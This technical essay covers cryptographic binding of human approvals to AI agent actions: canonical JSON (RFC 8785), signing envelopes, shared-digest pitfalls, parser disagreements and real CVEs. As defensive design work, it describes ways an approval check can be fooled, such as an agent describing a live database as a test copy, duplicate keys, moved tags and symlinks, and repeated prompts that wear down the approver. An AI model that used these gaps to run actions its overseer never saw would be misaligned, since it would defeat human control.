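ASU leaves the agent's explanation out of the manifest, so the user's signature doesn't cover it. Suppose Dana approves deleting a database because the agent described it as a test copy. Her signature proves which database she agreed to delete, but not what the agent told her about it.

Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation for a tool for running agents, takes the opposite approach. Its card is a record with five parts: the tool's name with a digest of its arguments, the agent's stated reasoning, an estimate of the possible damage, instructions for undoing the action, and an expiry time. The software hashes the whole record and rejects any decision that doesn't include the hash of a card it issued. For actions such as deleting data, the record includes a warning that they can't be undone, and removing the warning would change the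 hash.

Hashing what the software sent to the screen gives an investigator better evidence, since an agent that misled Dana would leave its words in the record. But a compromised chat program may have displayed something different. Bernstein also protects its log with a shared key, so an outsider still has to trust whoever holds that key.

The fields on Bernstein's card also make it a weaker display. According to the documentation, the card holds a digest of the arguments, not the arguments. The most readable account of the action would then be the agent's own, which is the part that Kodathala and colleagues found most dangerous for an approver who believes it.

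The two approaches are compatible if the software uses separate digests for the action and the card:

```
action digest = H( manifest )

card digest   = H( action digest, text shown,
                   agent's explanation, version of the card software )
```

Dana's device signs the card digest. Before the executor makes a call, it compares the call with the action digest in the signed record. If the agent rewords its explanation on a retry, the action digest stays the same, so the approval remains valid. An auditor can still check the original wording, because Dana's signature covers it.

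Storing the text of every card creates a privacy risk, since the text may include customers' addresses or the contents of private emails. The software could instead store only the manifest and the version of the card software, and redraw the card when somebody needs it. This works for the parts that trusted code computed, if someone keeps the old versions of the software. The software can't recompute the agent's explanation, so it has to save the explanation when it shows the card.

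## Canonical form or stored bytes

Software must determine a manifest's exact bytes before hashing them. It can canonicalize the manifest, so that anyone with the same data can rebuild the same bytes and check the digest. Or it can write the manifest once, hash and store those bytes, and later execute from them, so that nobody has to rebuild them.

Canonicalization makes the digest depend on the action rather than on how it was written. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, aims to give all semantically equivalent actions the same form, whatever framework or protocol they came through. The objection is that a canonicalizer is more code that can go wrong, and everyone who checks a digest needs one that produces the same output as all the others. The developers of in-toto, a framework for recording how software was built, moved away from canonicalization for this reason. Krishna's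 *in-toto*, a description of the project to replace the framework's signature format, states that canonicalization "should be avoided for security reasons".

### Two kinds of error

A canonicalizer can fail in two ways. Let m(r) be what the executor does when it receives the record r, and let c(r) be the bytes that the canonicalizer produces for r. For two records a and b:

```
false mismatch:   m(a) = m(b)   but   c(a) ≠ c(b)
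shared digest:    c(a) = c(b)   but   m(a) ≠ m(b)
```

A false mismatch occurs when the canonicalizer preserves a difference that doesn't affect execution, so the executor refuses an action that the person approved. If the canonicalizer instead removes a difference that does affect execution, two different actions share a digest, and approval of one also covers the other.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the software hashes each record exactly as it arrives, a single extra space causes a false mismatch, but no two actions can share a digest as long as the executor always reads the same bytes in the same way. Each canonicalization rule removes some false mismatches by treating two forms as equivalent, but it gives different actions the same digest wherever the forms differ in meaning. For example, ASU converts email addresses to lower case before hashing. That is right for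 nearly all mail systems, although the email standards allow a provider to treat "Ana" and "ana" as different mailboxes.

No canonicalizer can avoid both errors for every tool. Recognizing all equivalent shell commands would require determining what every command does. The designer therefore has to decide which error to risk when the meaning is unclear.

A false mismatch is usually safer than a shared digest. With a false mismatch, Dana sees that an action she approved didn't run, and she can approve it again. With a shared digest, an action she never saw runs under her approval, and every check passes. But a refusal can also do harm. If the shop's agent has permission to stop a faulty job that is sending out wrong prices, the job keeps sending them each time the agent's attempt is refused.

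False mismatches also weaken security, because they add to the prompts that wear down Dana's attention. ASU's merging of identical requests presumably doesn't help when the digests differ. The size of this effect is unknown, since Kodathala and colleagues only simulated such fatigue.

A mismatch caused by a model's rewording may require only one extra prompt. But if two components format a number differently, the mismatch happens every time, and Dana can approve the action ten times without it ever running. The operator's quickest fix is to drop that field from the digest. Actions that differ only in that field then have the same digest.

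### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Most of the designs that canonicalize use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020) published as RFC 8785. The RFC series contains the internet's technical standards, but RFC 8785 is an Informational document rather than a standard. It was an independent submission, and the RFC Editor takes no position on its value for deployment.

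Suppose the shop's agent proposes to halve the price of a coffee machine and to tell two colleagues:

```
{
  "tool": "set_price",
  "sku": "K-204",
  "discount": 0.50,
  "options": { "notify": ["ben", "ana"], "delay": 1E2 },
  "label": "Caf\u00e9\u000a1\/2 price"
}
```

JCS turns this record into bytes as follows.

1. **Check the input.** An object may not contain the same property name twice, text must be valid Unicode, and every number must fit the 64-bit floating-point format known as a double. JCS requires software to write anything larger or more precise as a string. This record passes.
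2. **Remove the whitespace** between the elements. Spaces inside strings stay.
3. **Write the numbers** the way JavaScript does (its formal name is ECMAScript). `0.50` becomes `0.5` and `1E2` becomes `100`.
4. **Write the strings** with as few escape codes as possible. `\u00e9` becomes the letter é, `\/` becomes a plain slash, and `\u000a`, a line break, becomes the short code `\n`. Quotation marks, backslashes and control characters keep an escape code.
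5. **Sort the properties** of every object by name, including objects inside other objects. Lists keep their order, so "ben" stays ahead of "ana".
6. **Encode the result in UTF-8**, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

The result is a single line, wrapped here to fit:

```
{"discount":0.5,"label":"Café\n1/2 price","options":
{"delay":100,"notify":["ben","ana"]},"sku":"K-204",
"tool":"set_price"}
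```

The word "Café" is encoded as the five bytes `43 61 66 c3 a9`, where the last two represent é. A program given the same data in a different order, with different spacing, or with `100.0` instead of `1E2` should produce the same bytes.

The third step is the hardest to program. JavaScript writes the shortest decimal that reads back as the same double, and switches to exponents for very large and very small values. It writes one millionth as `0.000001`, but the next double below it as `9.999999999999997e-7`. Rundgren and colleagues leave the algorithm out of the document because it is complex, and refer programmers to existing code such as V8, Google's JavaScript engine.

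The fifth step is also easy to get wrong, because JCS sorts names by their UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript and Java use to store text. UTF-16 splits an emoji into two units, and the first is smaller than the unit for some ordinary letters. In JCS's own test data, a grinning face therefore sorts before a Hebrew letter. A program that sorts by UTF-8 bytes puts the Hebrew letter first and gets a different digest.

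Rundgren and colleagues note that property names rarely contain anything but ASCII characters, which both orders sort the same way. Property names in an action manifest are less certain to be ASCII. The migration manifest uses file names as property names, and these can contain almost any character.

JCS stops with an error if it encounters broken Unicode or a number that JSON doesn't permit, such as infinity. Doubles distinguish negative zero from ordinary zero, but JCS writes both as `0`, so two different inputs can have the same digest. To prevent this, a verified correction from May 2024, listed on the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* page, recommends that a parser report an error when it encounters `-0`.

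Implementations go wrong in these details. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*, a chapter of a technical guide, lists four recurring kinds of bug: sorting by UTF-8 instead of UTF-16, misformatting numbers near the thresholds for exponent notation, broken Unicode, and negative zero or NaN. All four affect unusual inputs, so a test with ordinary records wouldn't find them.

Some evidence suggests that independent implementations can agree. *x402-canonicalisation-jcs* (Hopley, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft about receipts for payments by agents, reports 192 byte-for-byte agreements across JCS libraries in eight programming languages. Hopley's results are self-reported, and 192 comparisons can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. For numbers, Rundgren and colleagues suggest the tougher test of generating random doubles and comparing the output with V8's.

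Blockchain Commons is more skeptical and suggests asking people who have tried to deploy JCS how it went, but it offers no failure rates. It also has a stake in the comparison because it promotes a rival format, dCBOR, which it describes as having one representation for each piece of content.

### How Python's number format broke a digest

Developers sometimes skip the JCS library and use their programming language's built-in JSON function, set to sort names and remove spaces. In Python, the record for the coffee machine would then contain `"delay":100.0` and `"Caf\u00e9"`, which both differ from the JCS output, so the digest would be wrong. The IETF draft *Action Reference* (2026) says that this shortcut matches JCS only within a "safe band", which requires, among other things, that all values be plain ASCII text. The draft's own record nearly meets those conditions because it has only four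 fields, all strings. A manifest can't be so limited because it has to hold whatever arguments a tool takes.

Numbers caused a mismatch of this kind in Microsoft's approval design, ADR 0030. The design specifies RFC 8785, but its implementation writes floats, the type that programs use for numbers with a decimal point or exponent, in Python's format. The two formats agree for many values and differ for others:

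| Value | Python | JCS |
|---|---|---|
| One half | `0.5` | `0.5` |
| One, stored as a float | `1.0` | `1` |
| One hundred-thousandth | `1e-05` | `0.00001` |
| Ten quadrillion, stored as a float | `1e+16` | `10000000000000000` |

Kodathala and colleagues tested five sample floats and found that three would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. This is harmless if the same Python code computes every digest. But Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which includes ADR 0030, has both Python and TypeScript versions, and TypeScript uses JavaScript's number format. If the shop's approval service ran in Python and its payment service rebuilt the digest in TypeScript, the payment service would reject some valid approvals every time.

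This failure makes the payment service refuse an action that Dana approved, but it doesn't make the service accept one that she didn't, because Python's format still gives different numbers different text. Kodathala and colleagues therefore describe it as a parity failure that fails closed, not as a collision.

### One action, two digests

Formatting is the part of the problem that a standard can solve. Many false mismatches remain even when every party uses JCS correctly, because JCS doesn't know what a field means:

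| Two ways to write the same thing | With JCS | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `1.0` and `1` | Same digest | Use JCS everywhere |
| `1e-05` and `0.00001` | Same digest | Use JCS everywhere |
| The strings `"4.50"` and `"4.5"` | Different | Fix the number of decimals, or count in cents |
| `15:30:00Z` and `15:30:00.000Z` | Different | Prescribe one format for times |
| No timeout, and the default timeout of 600 seconds | Different | Fill in defaults before hashing |
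| `"bcc": null` and no `bcc` at all | Different | Choose one form for each field |
| `["ana", "ben"]` and `["ben", "ana"]` as recipients | Different | Sort lists whose order has no meaning |
| `migrate.py` and `/srv/shop/migrate.py` | Different | Convert to absolute paths |
| é as one character, and as e plus an accent | Different | Convert only where the tool treats them alike |

Storing amounts of money as strings keeps them exact but can give equal amounts different digests. Doubles can't represent most decimal fractions exactly, so Rundgren and colleagues expect software to keep amounts out of them, and recommend strings for numbers that need more precision. But JCS never changes the content of a string, so refunds of `"4.50"` and `"4.5"` have different digests, even though JCS would treat the numbers `4.50` and `4.5` alike. Counting in whole cents avoids both problems for ordinary amounts.

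Some programs change strings without the developer noticing. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a parser that converts certain strings to numbers or dates. When the program writes the record out again, `"055"` becomes `"55"` and a time gains three decimal places. They require the program to keep the original string for hashing and do the conversion separately.

Someone who knows the tool has to decide how to handle its default values. JSON itself has none, which is partly why JCS's designers expected it to avoid the trouble developers had had with signatures on XML, an older data format. But tools that take JSON input often have many defaults. If the agent omits the timeout on the first attempt and writes the default, 600, on the retry, the records differ even though the command will run identically. Adding defaults before hashing, as in the migration manifest, solves this.

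An empty field is riskier because its meaning depends on the tool. For an email, `"bcc": null` and no `bcc` both mean that nobody gets a hidden copy, so the software can safely remove the null. In a tool that updates customer records, `"phone": null` may delete the customer's phone number, while leaving out `phone` keeps it. If the canonicalizer removed every null, both updates would have the same digest, so the rule for removing nulls has to be part of each tool's definition instead.

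The same applies to lists. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another IETF draft, sorts the list of permissions an action requires before it applies JCS, since their order doesn't matter. But sorting the arguments of a command would be a serious mistake, because `cp old new` and `cp new old` copy in opposite directions.

ASU converts each file path to an absolute path, starting from the agent's workspace. It also follows symbolic links if the executor runs on the same machine as the gateway. Otherwise the gateway can't resolve the links, and two paths to the same file can still have different digests. ASU records a shell command as a list of arguments instead of one string, so an extra space between arguments doesn't change the digest.

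Unicode can represent é as a single character, with the bytes `c3 a9`, or as an e followed by a combining accent, with the bytes `65 cc 81`. The two look identical on a card. Unicode defines a conversion between them, but JCS deliberately requires every component to leave the text as it is. This produces a pointless mismatch for a customer's name, but it may be essential for a file name, because on many Linux systems the two spellings can name different files in the same directory.

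A different encoding such as dCBOR wouldn't settle these cases either. It could guarantee that a given list of recipients is always encoded the same way, but someone would still have to specify that their order doesn't matter.

### Hashing the bytes and keeping them

Stored-bytes designs avoid most of the problems in this catalogue because they never rewrite the record. JSON Web Signature (JWS), for example, converts the data to base64url, a fixed alphabet of letters, digits and two other characters, and signs the resulting text together with a short header. The recipient checks the signature on the text as it arrived, then decodes it, so the two sides don't need to agree on property order or number format.

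A newer format is the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, or DSSE, to which in-toto moved. According to Secure Systems Lab's *DSSE*, it avoids canonicalization to reduce the attack surface and accepts data in any encoding, not only JSON. An envelope for one of the shop's manifests would have the three fields that the notes in *Dead Simple Signing Envelope* describe:

```
{
  "payload": "<the manifest's bytes, in base64>",
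  "payloadType": "application/vnd.shop.manifest+json",
  "signatures": [ { "keyid": "...", "sig": "..." } ]
}
```

The signature doesn't cover this envelope. It covers a separate string of bytes called the pre-authentication encoding, which combines the type with the original manifest. For a tiny manifest, it would be:

```
DSSEv1 34 application/vnd.shop.manifest+json 15 {"db":"orders"}
```

The numbers 34 and 15 are the lengths of the type and the manifest. They fix where each part ends, which prevents the ambiguity that ASU avoids by putting its fields in a JSON object. Because the type is signed too, an attacker can't present a signed test report as a signed manifest, even if Dana's device uses the same key for both.

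Another advantage of JWS and DSSE is that software can verify the signature first and discard a forgery without parsing its payload. Software that uses JCS has to parse the data and check that it is valid before verifying the signature, because it can't rebuild the canonical bytes without parsing. An attacker with no key can therefore send the parser any input.

That benefit is smaller for approvals than for files from strangers. The gateway wrote the manifest, so its structure is trustworthy, but the agent supplied the arguments inside it, and a hostile argument in a correctly signed manifest reaches the parser either way.

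Rundgren and colleagues argue for canonicalization mainly because the record stays ordinary JSON after signing, which simplifies documentation and logging. If the payload is encoded in base64 instead, an engineer who searches the shop's logs for "orders" won't find the word.

Stored bytes are also easy to damage by accident. Some databases have a JSON column type that discards spaces and rearranges properties, and some network software rewrites JSON as it passes through. The record still means the same thing, but its digest no longer matches, which is another false mismatch. Storing and sending the manifest as plain bytes that no component interprets prevents this. It also preserves fields that older software doesn't recognize and might drop when rebuilding the record.

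### One parser for the stored bytes

Hashing the stored bytes doesn't ensure that all software will interpret them the same way. Software has to parse the manifest once to draw the approval card and again to run the action, and two parsers can read different actions from the same bytes, for example when a property name appears twice. Those two actions then share a digest, even though nobody canonicalized the manifest.

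The executor should therefore parse the stored bytes once, with a strict parser that rejects anything ambiguous, and use the result for the policy check, the card and the action. If the card appears on another device, the machine that parsed the manifest should also produce the card's text, as ASU's gateway does. Dana's phone then doesn't need to interpret the manifest.

A canonicalizer can serve as an extra check here. After parsing the stored bytes, the gateway can apply JCS to the result and compare the output with the bytes it started from:

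```
accept the manifest only if   JCS( parse( bytes ) ) = bytes
```

Canonicalization would drop a duplicate name, turn `-0` into `0`, and round a number with too many digits. In each case the comparison fails and the gateway refuses the manifest before anyone sees a card. A bug in the canonicalizer would most likely make this check refuse a good manifest. That would be inconvenient, but the bug can't change what runs, because the digest and the action both come from the stored bytes.

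### Who has to rebuild the digest

For a single executor, stored bytes are the better choice. The shop's gateway writes the manifest, hashes it, shows Dana the card and runs the action, so no one else has to produce the same bytes. If the gateway runs the stored record, as ASU does, canonicalization matters only for deciding whether an agent's retry is the same call and for letting auditors recompute the digest later. An error in the retry check causes an extra approval prompt.

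Several verifiers don't by themselves require a canonical form. If the gateway can send each verifier the manifest's bytes along with the approval, they can all hash what they received, which is how DSSE envelopes work. But a verifier about to act on a request of its own still has to compare that request with the manifest, field by field. Every question in the catalogue then applies to this comparison, such as whether a missing timeout equals 600.

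A canonical form is necessary when a verifier has only the digest and must rebuild the record from its own data. This can happen in ASU's token mode, because the token that reaches the shop's database service contains the digest but not the manifest. Unless the gateway also sends the manifest, the service has to construct the same record from the request and canonicalize it in exactly the same way.

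The receipts in *Acta Signed Receipts* have a similar purpose. Two policy engines can evaluate an action separately and each compute a digest from the agent's identity, the type of action, the permissions it needs and a timestamp. If the digests match, the engines have evaluated the same action, and neither has to trust the other. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a digest for matching records of actions that people have approved.

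Both engines have to take the timestamp from the request, because if each used its own clock, the two digests would almost never match. The Acta digest leaves out the action's arguments. That is acceptable for finding related records, but an approval bound to it wouldn't specify which database the agent may change.

Independent verifiers also need to know which rules produced a digest. Hopley's draft adds a small set of rules to JCS, which suggests JCS alone wasn't enough even for payment receipts. Each receipt has a field for the version of the rules, so an auditor can check the receipt years later. Mih and Sokolov, in *Canonical Payload Binding*, propose public registries of canonicalization methods in which nobody can change an existing entry.

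The version of the rules belongs inside the manifest, where the digest covers it. Suppose the shop changes its rules to sort the recipients of every email. A grant or an audit record created before the change may still be needed afterward. The executor then has to keep the old rules to check the old digests, or ask Dana to approve the grant again.

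## Different actions that share a hash

No collision for SHA-256 is publicly known, so anyone who wants one approval to cover two actions has little reason to attack the hash function. The usual cause of a shared digest is that the software discards part of an action before hashing it, and the executor still acts on that part. (Older functions are an exception. Researchers have produced different files with the same digest under both MD5 and SHA-1, so a new design shouldn't use either.)

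The simplest way for different actions to end up with the same hash is for the manifest to leave out a field in which they differ. Amazon's cloud services require a signature on most requests, but the storage service lets a client leave the body of a request unsigned. According to Huynh and Kerssens's *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services’ REST API Authentication Protocol*, the signed text then contains `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in place of the body's hash. The signature is therefore valid for any body. The omission is deliberate here, and the label makes it obvious to whoever checks the signature, but there is no such label when a developer forgets a field.

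Shortening the digest can also give different actions the same hash. If a system stores only the first eight hexadecimal characters (32 bits) of each digest to keep its logs readable, an agent that writes its own proposals would find two with the same short digest after about 80,000 attempts. Software can shorten a digest for display, but the executor has to compare all 64 characters.

### Joining fields without boundaries

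Software that joins fields end to end before hashing loses the boundaries between them. The fields "ab" and "c" give "abc", as do "a" and "bc", so both pairs produce the same hash. ASU avoids this ambiguity in its challenge.

PyCryptodome's *TupleHash128*, a documentation page for a Python cryptography library, gives the example of a payment system that joins the word "deposit", an amount and a username without separators. A deposit of 100 for user "000joe" and a deposit of 100,000 for "joe" both become `deposit100000joe`, so their hashes would be the same.

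Amazon's first scheme for signing requests had this flaw. It sorted a request's parameters, joined their names and values without separators, and computed a MAC of the result. Percival (2008) pointed out in *AWS signature version 1 is insecure* that `foo=bar` and `foob=ar` therefore had the same signature. This mattered most for websites that put their users' text into requests. A signature on a request to add a tag to a document could also be valid for a request to change the document's owner.

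Percival reported the problem in May 2008, and Amazon announced a new version of the scheme that December. He attributes the delay to the amount of work, which included updating Amazon's servers and its many client libraries. An approval system would face the same difficulty if outside services already checked its digests, so its designers should settle the encoding early. Early drafts of OAuth, a standard for giving one application access to another, had a similar problem, according to *Enigma rotors* (2008), a developer's blog post about Amazon's change.

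The fix is an injective encoding, which means that different lists of fields always give different bytes. A practical test is whether a program could recover the original fields from the bytes alone. Writing each field's length in front of it is enough. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a function called TupleHash that does this for lists of strings. Before hashing, it encodes the two lists like this:

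```
("ab", "c")     01 10 61 62    01 08 63
("a", "bc")     01 08 61       01 10 62 63
```

The bytes 61, 62 and 63 are the letters a, b and c. The bytes 10 and 08 are hexadecimal for 16 and 8, the lengths in bits, and each 01 means the length takes one byte. The letters are in the same order in both lines, but the lengths differ, so the digests differ too.

TupleHash works well for a short list such as an approval identifier, a nonce and a digest. It is less suitable for a whole manifest, which has optional and nested fields. It also accepts only strings, so the number 1 and the text "1" get the same hash unless the software adds their types. JSON suits a manifest better because it marks names, types and boundaries.

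Plain joining is safe when at most one part can vary in length, because a program can still find where each part ends. SUDP's signed value joins a label, a random value and a digest, and is safe if it meets this condition.

### Tags for purpose and version

Even when a digest is unambiguous, a signature over it can be misused if the signed data doesn't include the signature's purpose. Suppose the shop wants a signed record of every decision, so Dana's phone signs the manifest's digest whether she approves or refuses the action. If both signatures cover only the digest, the record of a refusal is also a valid approval.

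The remedy is a purpose tag inside the signed data. ASU's tag is `ASU-APPROVAL-v2`, and a signed refusal would need a different one. TupleHash accepts a tag as a separate input, called a custom string in the *Struct TupleHash* documentation for the Rust library tiny-keccak. In Amazon's current signing scheme, the signed text includes the date, region and service, so a signature made for the storage service isn't valid for another one. Huynh and Kerssens tried altering the signed parts of requests and found no change that Amazon accepted.

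The executor must require the tag it expects. If it accepts whatever tag the record contains, a signed refusal will again pass as an approval.

The version number prevents a different confusion. Suppose the shop's refund tool counts money in cents, and an update changes it to dollars:

```
{ "tool": "refund", "order": "17", "amount": 500 }
```

Suppose Dana approves a $5 refund, recorded as `amount: 500` because the tool counts in cents. Before the refund runs, the shop installs an update that makes the tool read amounts in dollars, so the same record now refunds $500. If the manifest includes the tool's schema version, the update changes the digest and the executor refuses the old approval. A clearer field name, such as `amount_cents`, would also make the change harder to miss.

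### Long numbers that lose a digit

JavaScript programs, and many others, store numbers as doubles, which can represent every whole number up to 2^53, or 9007199254740992. Above that, they can represent only every second whole number, then every fourth, and so on. A program that reads 9007199254740993 as a double therefore gets 9007199254740992. If these are account numbers, two manifests that differ only in the account will then have the same digest.

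JCS rules out such numbers, and Rundgren and colleagues advise keeping whole numbers at or below 9007199254740991. But an ordinary JavaScript parser rounds the number without reporting an error. The canonicalizer then receives only the rounded number, which is valid, so it doesn't reject it.

Python reads whole numbers exactly, so a Python executor that worked from the agent's original request would pay the account ending in 993 under an approval for the one ending in 992. An executor that used the rounded record would pay the account ending in 992, which matches the digest and the card but is the wrong account.

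Rounding is more dangerous for identifiers than for amounts. An error of one in a sixteen-digit number of cents changes a payment by a cent, but the same error in an account number may identify a stranger's account. Many databases use 64-bit identifiers, which can have up to nineteen digits. At the top of that range, neighboring doubles are 1,024 apart, so about a thousand identifiers round to the same double.

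Identifiers should therefore be strings, and the tool's schema should reject numbers in identifier fields. Converting a number to a string after parsing doesn't help, because the parser has already rounded it.

### Two parsers, two actions

A JSON record can contain the same property name twice:

```
{ "tool": "refund", "order": "17",
  "amount_cents": 500, "amount_cents": 50000 }
```

When a manifest repeats a key, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the software that draws the approval card keeps the first and the payment service keeps the last, Dana approves a $5 refund and the shop refunds $500, even though both programs hash the same bytes.

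JCS forbids repeated names, but many parsers silently discard one of the values, so a canonicalizer that runs after parsing can't detect the repetition. The parser itself has to reject the record, which is why the previous section recommends a strict parser.

The same kind of mismatch broke the security of ruby-saml, a widely used login library, in 2025. The library lets applications accept signed XML statements from a company's central login service about who a user is. GitHub Security Lab reports that ruby-saml used two XML parsers for different tasks, and that the parsers could build entirely different documents from the same input, so the same search could return a different element in each. Someone with a valid signed statement could use this to sign in as another user.

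Researchers found two ways the parsers disagreed, and the maintainers fixed both on 12 March 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025), the US vulnerability database's entry for one of these flaws, lists versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 as fixed. The signatures were sound, but the design wrongly relied on one parser's reading of a document to validate another's. A safer design takes the user's identity from the same parsed element whose signature it checked. Likewise, an executor should run the same parsed record that it matched to the approval.

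This problem is older than AI agents. Amazon acknowledged in AWS's *Reported SOAP Request Parsing Vulnerabilities* (2011) that errors in parsing an XML-based request format could have let its services process crafted requests with duplicate elements. Amazon said it had corrected the errors and that they had affected no customers.

A later flaw in ruby-saml involved a canonicalizer that failed without reporting an error. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), the XML software could return an empty string for invalid input, and ruby-saml hashed it as if canonicalization had succeeded. Every document that failed this way had the same digest. Version 1.12.4 had fixed the parser disagreement but still had this flaw, which was absent from version 1.18.0.

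The same mistake is possible in an approval system that uses JSON. Its canonicalizer should report a failure as an error, and the executor should then refuse the action. As an extra precaution, the executor can reject the SHA-256 digest of empty input, which begins with `e3b0c442`, because no real manifest is empty.

### Normalizing too much

In two flaws that OpenClaw fixed in early 2026, the software checked a tidied version of a command and ran the original.

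GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes the first, in which OpenClaw identified an approved command by its displayed text, with the spaces around each part trimmed, but ran the untrimmed parts. A program's file name can end in a space, so `backup` and `backup` followed by a space can be two different programs. Both had the same approval identity, so the approver could have seen one while the machine ran the other. The entry rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

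OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.25. The general fix is to hash the list of arguments the executor will pass to the operating system, with every space intact. The card should put each argument in quotation marks so a trailing space is visible.

The second flaw involved `env`, a standard program that can start another command and split text into its arguments. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's check removed the `env` wrapper and evaluated the command inside, while the machine could still run the original wrapper and interpret the text differently. A command could therefore pass the check as harmless and trusted but do something else when run. The flaw affected OpenClaw's list of trusted commands rather than a digest, but a digest of the unwrapped command would have had the same weakness.

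In version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw began using one planned list of arguments for both the check and the run. It also blocks wrappers that change what a command means and rejects unrecognized short options for trusted programs. Some harmless commands presumably fail as a result, but that is safer than letting harmful ones run.

ASU normalizes more than OpenClaw did, but it avoids both of these flaws because the gateway runs the normalized record. For example, ASU converts email addresses to lower case, and the gateway hashes, displays and uses the same lower-case address. If a mail provider treats upper and lower case as different, the message may miss the mailbox that the agent specified, but it can't go to an address that Dana's card didn't show.

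ASU converts international domain names to ASCII with a standard called IDNA. A name with a Cyrillic look-alike letter becomes a visibly different string, which preserves a difference that a person would probably miss. But the 2003 version of IDNA changes the German letter ß to "ss", whereas the 2008 version keeps it distinct, so two separately owned domains can become the same name under the older rules. A gateway should apply the same version as the software that delivers the mail.

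ASU's rule for web addresses is harder to judge. The gateway reduces an address to its scheme, host, port and path. For this address, it would keep everything before the question mark:

```
https://api.shop.example/orders?status=abandoned
```

The query string, the part of a URL after the question mark, often determines what a request does. A request to delete abandoned orders and a request to delete all orders may differ only in the query string.

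Kodathala and colleagues don't specify whether the gateway records the query string in a separate argument. If it does, the digest covers the query string and the rule is harmless. If the gateway drops the query string completely, the executor sends the stored address without it. The card and the request would then agree, but the request might delete every order. That would be a serious fault, although not a case of two actions sharing a digest.

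Different actions would share a digest only if some component acted on the full address while the digest covered the shortened one. This could happen in ASU's token mode, where an outside service compares its own request with the digest in the token. If the service shortened the address by the same rule and had no separate record of the query string, one token would be valid for every query on that path. Grants could have the same problem. They keep web addresses fixed, but if an address is fixed only up to the question mark, the agent can choose the rest.

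The safest rule is to keep the query string exactly as the executor will send it, or to have the tool's schema list each permitted parameter as a separate argument. Software can drop the fragment, the part of a web address after a `#`, because clients don't send it to the server.

### Names that can move

A manifest can be complete and unambiguous when Dana approves it and later refer to something else. Suppose the shop's agent asks to deploy the website version with the Git tag `v2.1`. A tag is a name for one saved state of a project, and someone with the right access can move it to another. If someone moves the tag after Dana approves, the manifest and its digest stay the same, but the agent deploys a different version of the website.

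Before approval, the software should look up the tag and put its commit identifier, which permanently names one saved state, in the manifest. The executor then has to deploy that commit. If it deploys by tag instead, the shop may get a different version from the one in the manifest. Many projects still use SHA-1 for commit identifiers, so a SHA-256 digest of the built files is a stronger choice for an important release.

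A file path can also come to point somewhere else after approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested one such case in scripted trials, where a symbolic link's destination changed after the approval. The attack succeeded every time when the approval named no specific action or was a one-time code. It failed in every design that bound the approval to the call. Those designs all ran on ASU's gateway, which can resolve links before hashing. An executor on another machine would have to report the real path to the gateway.

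The equivalent for a host name is the server's public key, as in the migration manifest. For a person or company, it is an account identifier that the provider never reassigns. An email address is weaker because a company may give a former employee's address to a new employee.

### Testing a canonicalizer

Developers can look for shared digests with property tests, which generate many inputs and check that a rule holds for all of them. The rule here is that two records must have different digests if they make the executor do different things.

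Random pairs of records are nearly useless for this. Two random manifests differ in dozens of ways, so their digests will differ even if the canonicalizer ignores several fields. The test should instead make one small change at a time:

| Change to the record | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Move one character from the end of a field to the start of the next | Fields joined without boundaries |
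| Change only the schema version | No version in the digest |
| Add one to a nineteen-digit identifier | Numbers read as doubles |
| Replace the number 1 with the text "1" | Types lost |
| Add a space to the end of a program's name | Excess trimming |
| Change only the query string of a web address | Shortened addresses |
| Reverse a command's arguments | Sorting where order matters |

The test also has to determine which changes matter, which it can do by running both records against a stand-in tool that logs exactly what it receives. If the tool receives different arguments, the digests have to differ. Comparing the parsed records wouldn't be enough, because in the OpenClaw flaw the difference appeared only when the machine ran the command. Kodathala and colleagues similarly judged success in their experiments from a mock ledger of what had happened, never from the agent's own report.

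Property tests can miss an error because they cover only the changes someone thought to include. A developer who forgot the query string when writing the canonicalizer may well forget it in the test.

When several programs compute the digest, they also need shared test vectors, which are fixed inputs with their correct outputs. Rundgren and colleagues point to a large file of sample numbers. Amazon publishes a test suite for its current signing scheme, and Bazel's source code includes a copy. Vectors can reveal faults in a specification as well as in code. Percival found an ambiguity in Amazon's draft documentation when he tested a program he had written from it against Amazon's own servers.

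A useful test vector file for manifests would contain the canonical bytes as well as the digest, because two different digests don't show where the programs diverged. It would also contain records that every program must refuse, such as one with a repeated property name or a long account number written as a number rather than a string. Without these, a lenient parser would pass all the tests.

Agreement between programs doesn't show that the digest covers enough of the action. If a specification drops the query string, correct implementations in eight languages will all compute the same digest for two requests that differ only in their query strings. The vector file should therefore include pairs of similar actions whose digests must differ.

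## What happens when the hashes do not match

When a deployment script switches `DB_HOST` to the live server after Dana's approval, the two digests show only that the manifests differ. They would look just as unrelated if an attacker had replaced the whole command, or if another component had written the expiry time in a different format. The executor therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on the cause of the mismatch.

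### Refuse, run the stored copy, or accept a smaller action

The strictest rule is to refuse the action and ask for a new approval. This rule needs no code to decide which differences matter, which removes a possible source of bugs. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a permission language for agents, applies the rule before its ordinary permission checks by requiring each protected call to have an unused permit for that exact operation and those exact arguments. Microsoft's implementation of ADR 0030 also refuses, with the error `action_digest_mismatch`.

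Refusing an action when the hashes differ delays work and takes up the approver's attention. If a harmless difference stops a migration at night, the migration waits until Dana wakes up. An agent that words its call slightly differently on every attempt could keep asking her for approval without ever completing the action.

Executing only the stored manifest removes that problem. The agent sends just the approval's identifier, and the executor runs the same stored copy it used to generate the approval card. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that works this way. When a call needs approval, the system saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The agent can do other work while it waits. After approval, the system loads the saved copy and continues from where it stopped.

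A stored manifest can still go out of date. The executor can start the migration with the recorded `DB_HOST`, so the switch to the live server has no effect. But if a colleague has applied another migration in the meantime, the executor can't restore the database to the state Dana approved, so it has to refuse.

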